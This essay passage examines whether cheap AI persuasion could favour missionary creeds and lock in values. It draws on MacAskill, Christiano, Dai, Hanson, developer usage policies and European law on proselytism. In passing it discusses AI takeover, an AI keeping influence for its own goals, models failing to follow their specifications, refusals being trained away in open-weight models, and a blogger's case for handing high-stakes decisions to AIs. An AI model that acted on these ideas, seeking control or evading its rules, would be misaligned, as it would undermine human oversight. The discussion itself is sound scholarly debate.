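Garfinkel's reading of history gives this view some support. He thinks the average human society changed enormously between 10,000 BC and AD 1000, and that it would have changed less than half as much without new technology and economic growth. If technology drives most long-run change, later inventions could undo the effects of AI persuasion. Better filters, for example, might favor creeds that keep their members happy over those that recruit new ones.

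MacAskill replies that a long period of change does not mean change will continue forever, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles into a slot. Inventions would stop disrupting society once people had discovered nearly everything, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. These are ways the future could settle, but they don't show that it will settle soon.

He himself expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by only about a third this century, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. That reduction includes every other way people might fix the future's course, such as military coups and the settlement of space, so missionary creeds could account for only part of it.

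### Whether competition would continue

Values might instead keep changing because nobody can stop them from competing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. But early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if asked.

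Assadi describes two ways competition could have permanent effects. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that were most competitive at that point might stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what people valued before anyone was able to choose the future, so that even a careful choice would start from the altered values. Selection for missionary creeds could work in this second way. Even if people held a free and thorough long reflection, most of the participants might have inherited their starting values from successful recruiters.

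Assadi argues that avoiding an evolutionary future would require at least one of three things: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Cooperation does not always need a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves. Assadi gives no probability that all three will fail, but he explains how to calculate one. Someone who thought that each had an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, would put the chance that all three fail at 12.5 percent. If an evolutionary future would be inevitable without them, this person would have to give it a probability of at least 12.5 percent to be consistent.

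MacAskill's list of things that could make values permanent includes something similar to each of the three: a world government, treaties that AGIs enforce, and territory that is easy to defend. A world that escaped endless competition would therefore have some of the means to lock in values, whether or not people had finished reflecting.

Competition might also prevent any exact set of values from lasting. A group that insists on perfect copies has to check every successor, so a less strict group can expand faster. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but some of those colonies became very influential and kept much of the parent culture. Similarly, a sect that trained each convert for years might lose ground to an offshoot that let anyone preach. The offshoot's doctrines could then keep changing while the duty to recruit remained.

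In a talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the related question of whether good values could compete in the long run with "locust-like" ones, which pursue growth and power for their own sake, even in a world that had solved alignment. Christiano would answer that patient people with good values can copy the locusts' strategy and enjoy the results later. That works only if they can keep their successors loyal without falling behind. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how difficult it will be to copy values accurately, which nobody yet knows.

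### What persuasion needs from power

Hanson thinks that MacAskill treats two different routes to fixed values as one. In the first, a power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any departure from them. In the second, many competitors evolve in a stable environment until the fittest values become the most common. Hanson doubts that a takeover is likely, because he thinks it could only happen if an AI improved so suddenly that nobody could compete with it. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would probably meet alien rivals in about a billion years. But he guesses that values would converge much faster under central control than through competition, so he is wary of giving anyone the power to regulate competition.

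Selection for proselytizing values belongs to the evolutionary route. If Hanson is right about the speeds, recruiting alone would probably take a long time to make any values permanent, and someone with more direct control could interrupt the process. The danger is greatest if a creed grows by persuasion and then gains enough power to prevent later change.

Persuasion alone could go part of the way toward fixing a creed's values in place. It could win a majority, which in a democracy can change schools, laws and perhaps the constitution. It could also lead people to choose a tutor that shares their faith, or to make their own beliefs permanent if the technology existed. These steps would put many people beyond the reach of argument without using force. But they would not bind those who refused, and a community that wanted to keep unwilling members would need some power over them.

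Worldwide lock-in would take much more than persuasion. Finnveden and colleagues claim that an AGI-based institution could pursue its aims for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The institution might have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving to settle space.

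But converts can bring power with them. Assadi asks which state someone in AD 600 would have predicted might come to control the whole Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and a forecaster who considered only existing states would have missed the rise of Islam, which soon combined a new faith with a conquering army. Christianity instead gained a state through the conversion of Constantine, who commanded the Roman legions. Stark estimates that fewer than one in six people in the empire were Christian at the time.

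## Ways to weaken the selection, and their costs

Most proposals for weakening the selection would have to take effect before a creed has an army, because argument can do little against it after that. Some would protect people's thinking from competition for converts. Others would limit what AI does for persuaders, punish certain methods of persuasion, or build AI that helps people reflect. All of them have drawbacks, which often affect people who have done nothing wrong.

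### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano has proposed keeping deliberation separate from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people toward whichever ideologies spread best. If the two were separate, an ideology could win the competition without determining what people ultimately valued. The proposal would therefore mainly weaken the fifth premise, that values become fixed before reflection ends.

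The simplest way to weaken the selection would be to stop competing until everyone has finished thinking. Christiano thinks this would be very hard, because it would mean halting any economic development that could give one side an advantage later. In his alternative, two people, Alice and Bob, have their AIs compete for them. The AIs earn money, fight if they must and keep their owners safe, while Alice and Bob think at their own pace. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the influence gained. This needs intent-aligned AI, since an AI with its own goals would keep that influence for itself.

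Persuasion is the scheme's weak point. Alice and Bob have to talk to reach a compromise, and each knows things the other doesn't, but the same conversations let each manipulate the other, for example by leaving things out or playing on fears. They might even race to become smarter to win the argument, though both would rather go slowly. Christiano, who credits much of this worry to Wei Dai, says that intent alignment does not solve it and that there may be no clean answer.

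One option is for Alice and Bob to deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. They could still deal with each other but could not really learn from each other. Reuniting would also be difficult, because either might have decided in the meantime to treat the other as an opponent. Christiano suggests that they could share details of their histories, or each join a new community built for the purpose, with origins that both sides trust, though he calls these approaches exotic.

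The other option is to agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. Whole societies could adopt such norms, but they might have to do so early. Christiano points out that people have more reason to promise each other respect before they know which of them will end up stronger. The choirmaster would therefore get the best terms by negotiating before the missionary community began to grow.

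The missionaries would lose the most from separation, and they might refuse it. People who believe God has told them to preach now cannot easily agree to wait a century. Christiano expects resistance from anyone who can afford a lot of advertising or whose position sounds best in a shouting match. They could use those advantages to prevent any separation while they still have them.

### Whether competition keeps thinking honest

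Separation could also remove a useful check on bad thinking. A community that reasons badly normally loses influence to people with more accurate views. If its AIs protected its wealth regardless of what it believed, it could spend a fortune on projects that nobody really liked. Christiano finds this scary but still favors separation on balance.

Dai was more worried, and asked whether deliberation had progressed this far only because of competition. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing, since people also use beliefs to show which group they belong to.

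He thought that failures of deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10 percent would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second.

Neither Christiano nor Dai had much evidence. Christiano saw little support for the idea that standards of reasoning would decline permanently in many places. Dai accepted that direct evidence was hard to find, but answered that standards were already declining badly. He described people close to him who had become sure that the 2020 US election was stolen, and said he could not talk them out of it. He also asked why Christiano expected nearly everyone to give up bad ideas eventually.

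Even if Dai is right, the competition he credits rewarded societies for having accurate beliefs about the physical world. Competition for converts rewards recruiting, so limiting it would not necessarily remove the pressure to be accurate that he wants to keep. Christiano suggests allowing safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

Christiano thinks most of the loss from easy failures comes from people permanently committing to a poor view, rather than from bad reasoning itself. He would therefore restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, and he calls such restrictions "paternalistic". They could stop a zealot from making his faith unshakable, but could also prevent a modest community from permanently protecting itself against missionaries.

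### What developers let persuaders do

AI developers can weaken the second premise, that AI makes persuasion cheap, by having their models refuse some persuasion requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example much like the missionaries' letters, in which a user asks for a letter that plays on his neighbor John's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse and offer to help with a persuasive letter not aimed at anyone in particular.

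Another user describes himself as a father of two and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. He should get relevant information and general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could evade the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule covers political views and does not mention religious ones.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also ban political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* says a campaign may use AI to draft a speech that a person will give, but not to produce messages at scale or decide which voter gets which message. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the ban will continue while the public, policymakers and campaigns develop norms for AI in politics.

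Anthropic has loosened its limits on political content. It once forbade users to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, but the version of its *Usage Policy* that took effect on November 12, 2026 (a date recorded by the policy tracker ConductAtlas) no longer does. When Anthropic tested its models on 600 election-related prompts, it counted requests to create campaign content as legitimate. Its current rules focus on deception, including fake accounts and hidden sponsors.

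| Use of AI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a speech for a candidate | Allowed | Allowed |
| Campaign emails tailored to groups of voters | Banned | No specific ban if honest about their source |
| A public chatbot for a political campaign | Banned | No specific ban, but it must disclose that it is an AI |
| A public chatbot for a church | No specific ban | No specific ban, but it must disclose that it is an AI |
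| Fake accounts posing as believers | Banned | Banned |
| Messages that exploit a person's vulnerability | Banned | Banned |

A church, unlike a political party, can therefore build something like FaithBot on OpenAI's models. Other rules would still limit the missionaries. OpenAI forbids profiling people or inferring sensitive traits, so asking its assistant to find neighbors who are lonely or in doubt would probably break the rules. Anthropic forbids using its AI to convince people that they are talking to a human, which should rule out having it chat with someone for a year in a convert's name. But both companies would allow an honest letter sent openly by the missionaries, unless they sent so many that it counted as spam.

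These limits mostly concern how people persuade, while the selection depends on how much they recruit. In the conspiracy experiments, telling an AI to use only true claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories. Suppose developers' rules made view A that much less convincing without affecting view B. At ten cents a conversation, A would take about 20 years instead of 5 to reach half the population. It would still win, because its holders would still spend ten times as much on recruiting as B's.

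OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning directly limits the amount of recruiting. Extending the ban to every moral and religious cause would slow missionary creeds much more, but it would also hold back campaigners against slavery or factory farming. Large, established groups would lose the least, since they already have schools, pulpits and broadcasters.

Models do not always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79 percent for following OpenAI's own specification, and a lower score on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since released much newer models, so these scores are better evidence that written rules can fail than of how often they fail now.

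Developers also have to decide whether to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its safety framework and chose to handle it through its rules for users instead. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

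Usage rules give a developer little control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot see what users do with the model or cut off their access, and a user with some skill can train away its refusals. Switching to an open-weight model need not make the persuasion much less effective. In the British experiments, a fairly simple method made a small, freely available model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

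Developers' rules mainly disadvantage the groups that obey them. A mission that discloses its chatbot and refuses to exploit lonely people may lose converts to a rival that downloads a model, conceals the chatbot, and exploits lonely people. If the rules stop only scrupulous recruiters, they change which proselytizing creeds spread but do little to help creeds that proselytize less.

### Where the law draws the line

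Governments can punish people beyond a developer's reach. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

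Because the law requires harm, it is of limited use against missionary AI. A chatbot that tricked a man into giving away his savings might well break the law, but one that honestly persuaded him to change his religion would not, even if it did the same to a million others. If he was lonely or had religious doubts, his lawyers would have to show that this was the kind of social situation the law covers.

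European human-rights law has dealt more directly with conversion. Greek police arrested Minos Kokkinakis more than sixty times after he became a Jehovah's Witness in 1936. In March 1986 he and his wife visited a woman in Crete whose husband was the cantor at the local Orthodox church. They talked to her for ten or fifteen minutes, and her husband told the police. She testified that the conversation had not affected her beliefs, but the Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism.

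The law they applied dates from the dictatorship of the late 1930s. It prohibits trying to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". The appeal court objected that he had analyzed Scripture too skillfully for the woman to answer him.

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that religious freedom includes "the right to try to convince one's neighbour", because without that right the freedom to change religion would probably mean nothing in practice. The court distinguished this from improper proselytism, which might involve offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress, or even brainwashing. It declined to define improper proselytism in the abstract.

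Greece lost at the European Court of Human Rights because the Greek courts had repeated the wording of the law without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong. The judgment left the law in place. Judge Pettiti thought the Court should have gone further, and argued in a separate opinion that such a law could punish the slightest attempt to convince somebody.

The law did serious harm to a small religious minority. By figures that the government did not dispute, police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208, so for most of them the arrest itself was the only punishment. Since 1975 the constitution has banned proselytism by any religion, but Kokkinakis argued that a prosecution for converting people to the Orthodox Church was almost unimaginable.

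In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Greece to punish three Pentecostal air force officers for trying to convert airmen of lower rank. The officers' church expects every believer to evangelize, and one airman described about eighty religious conversations with two of them. The court reasoned that a subordinate cannot easily walk away from a superior, so persuasion can become pressure even when the superior does not intend it.

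The same judgment protected the officers' preaching to civilians. One civilian, whose marriage was breaking down, said the officers had told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. The judges found no improper pressure, because she had first sought the officers out and was later able to cut off contact.

By this standard, the missionaries' letters would probably be legal, because the neighbor, though lonely, can throw them away. An AI tutor that a child has to use at school is much closer to the officers' case, and an AI companion that someone has come to depend on may be too. Both judgments concern people who spoke for themselves, so a court could still decide that the right to convince one's neighbor does not extend to using software to convince a million people.

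### AI that helps people reflect

A different approach would strengthen the listener. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill describes a range of possible AI characters, from one that obeys completely to one that pursues only its own goals. He wants something in between, an AI that has some broad concern for others and helps its users reflect on their values but doesn't promote a particular moral view.

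The neighbor's assistant could then ask him what he would have thought of the letters before they started arriving, or suggest that he talk to people who had left the faith. The missionaries' assistant might ask him whether he would welcome a year of letters. These measures target the fourth premise, because careful reflection may make people more likely to adopt better-supported views.

Wiblin objected that many people find this creepy. They might like an AI that nudged them toward values they already held, but few would want one made by people with a very different philosophy. MacAskill himself notes that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion. A company that got this wrong could influence more people than any church, and it might not notice that it was promoting its own view.

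Users also choose their assistants, so a devout family could avoid one that raised doubts. The people most willing to use a reflective AI would probably be those already willing to reconsider, including many with modest values. The AI might protect them from recruiters, but it would do little to stop recruiters from trying.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further, arguing that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions because AIs could be wiser, more virtuous and quick enough to cope with very rapid change. The blogger says people should first have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and good at philosophy, and should test them on smaller tasks such as running a company. The AIs should also remain willing to change their values for good reasons, so that the handover does not lock in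 their initial beliefs.

Such a handover would make the number of converts matter less. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to act as a kind of parliament, with seats given to moral theories in proportion to how many people would accept each one after ideal reflection. A creed that had converted half the world would get half the seats only if its converts would still hold it after reflecting, which could happen if recruiting had also changed how they reflected.

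Recruiters could then target the AI itself. An AI that changes its values in response to arguments might also be open to a missionary AI's arguments. Dai saw the same difficulty for people who are still unsure what they value. A very capable AI might resist manipulation far better than people do, but nobody could safely assume so before handing over control.

Humanity as a whole would lose control of the most important decisions to AIs. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to voters handing power to elected representatives, and suggests that people could keep control of nearby resources while AIs decided what to do with distant parts of space. But voters can take power back at the next election. If people could also take power back from the AIs, a creed that had won over a majority could do so too.

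### Whether the rules impose values themselves

A common objection to all these proposals is that a rule against spreading values itself imposes a value on others. To a missionary who believes that unconverted people face eternal punishment, a limit on preaching is not neutral, because it forces him to act as though saving his neighbors mattered less than leaving them undisturbed.

MacAskill accepts part of this objection. In a passage Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His examples include certain forms of free speech, and international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. Christiano's restriction on binding commitments involves the same paradox, because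 it would work only if it were itself hard to undo.

MacAskill argues in defense that having no rules isn't neutral either. Cultural evolution would then decide the outcome, and the ideologies that built the strongest militaries and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress the rest. This is a good reply to the view that doing nothing avoids imposing values, but it doesn't show that a particular rule is fair. A ban on deception holds every creed to the same standard and leaves all of them free to preach. But a ban on recruiting would barely affect communities that seek few converts, while forbidding missionaries to do what they consider a duty.

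Hanson worries more about who would enforce the rules. He argues that any power strong enough to hold the world in a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could also impose its own values permanently. He suspects that many people favor such controls because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair contest. He does not accuse MacAskill of this, since MacAskill is less sure that today's popular values are the best ones.

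Hanson's warning applies more strongly to rules that take more power to enforce. An ordinary regulator could require churches to disclose that they run a chatbot, and courts could stop officers from preaching to their subordinates, but neither rule would do much to slow the spread of a creed whose missionaries are honest. Stopping everyone from running a missionary AI on an open-weight model would require a way to inspect private computers worldwide, and a government with that power could also use it to search for evidence of beliefs it disapproves of.
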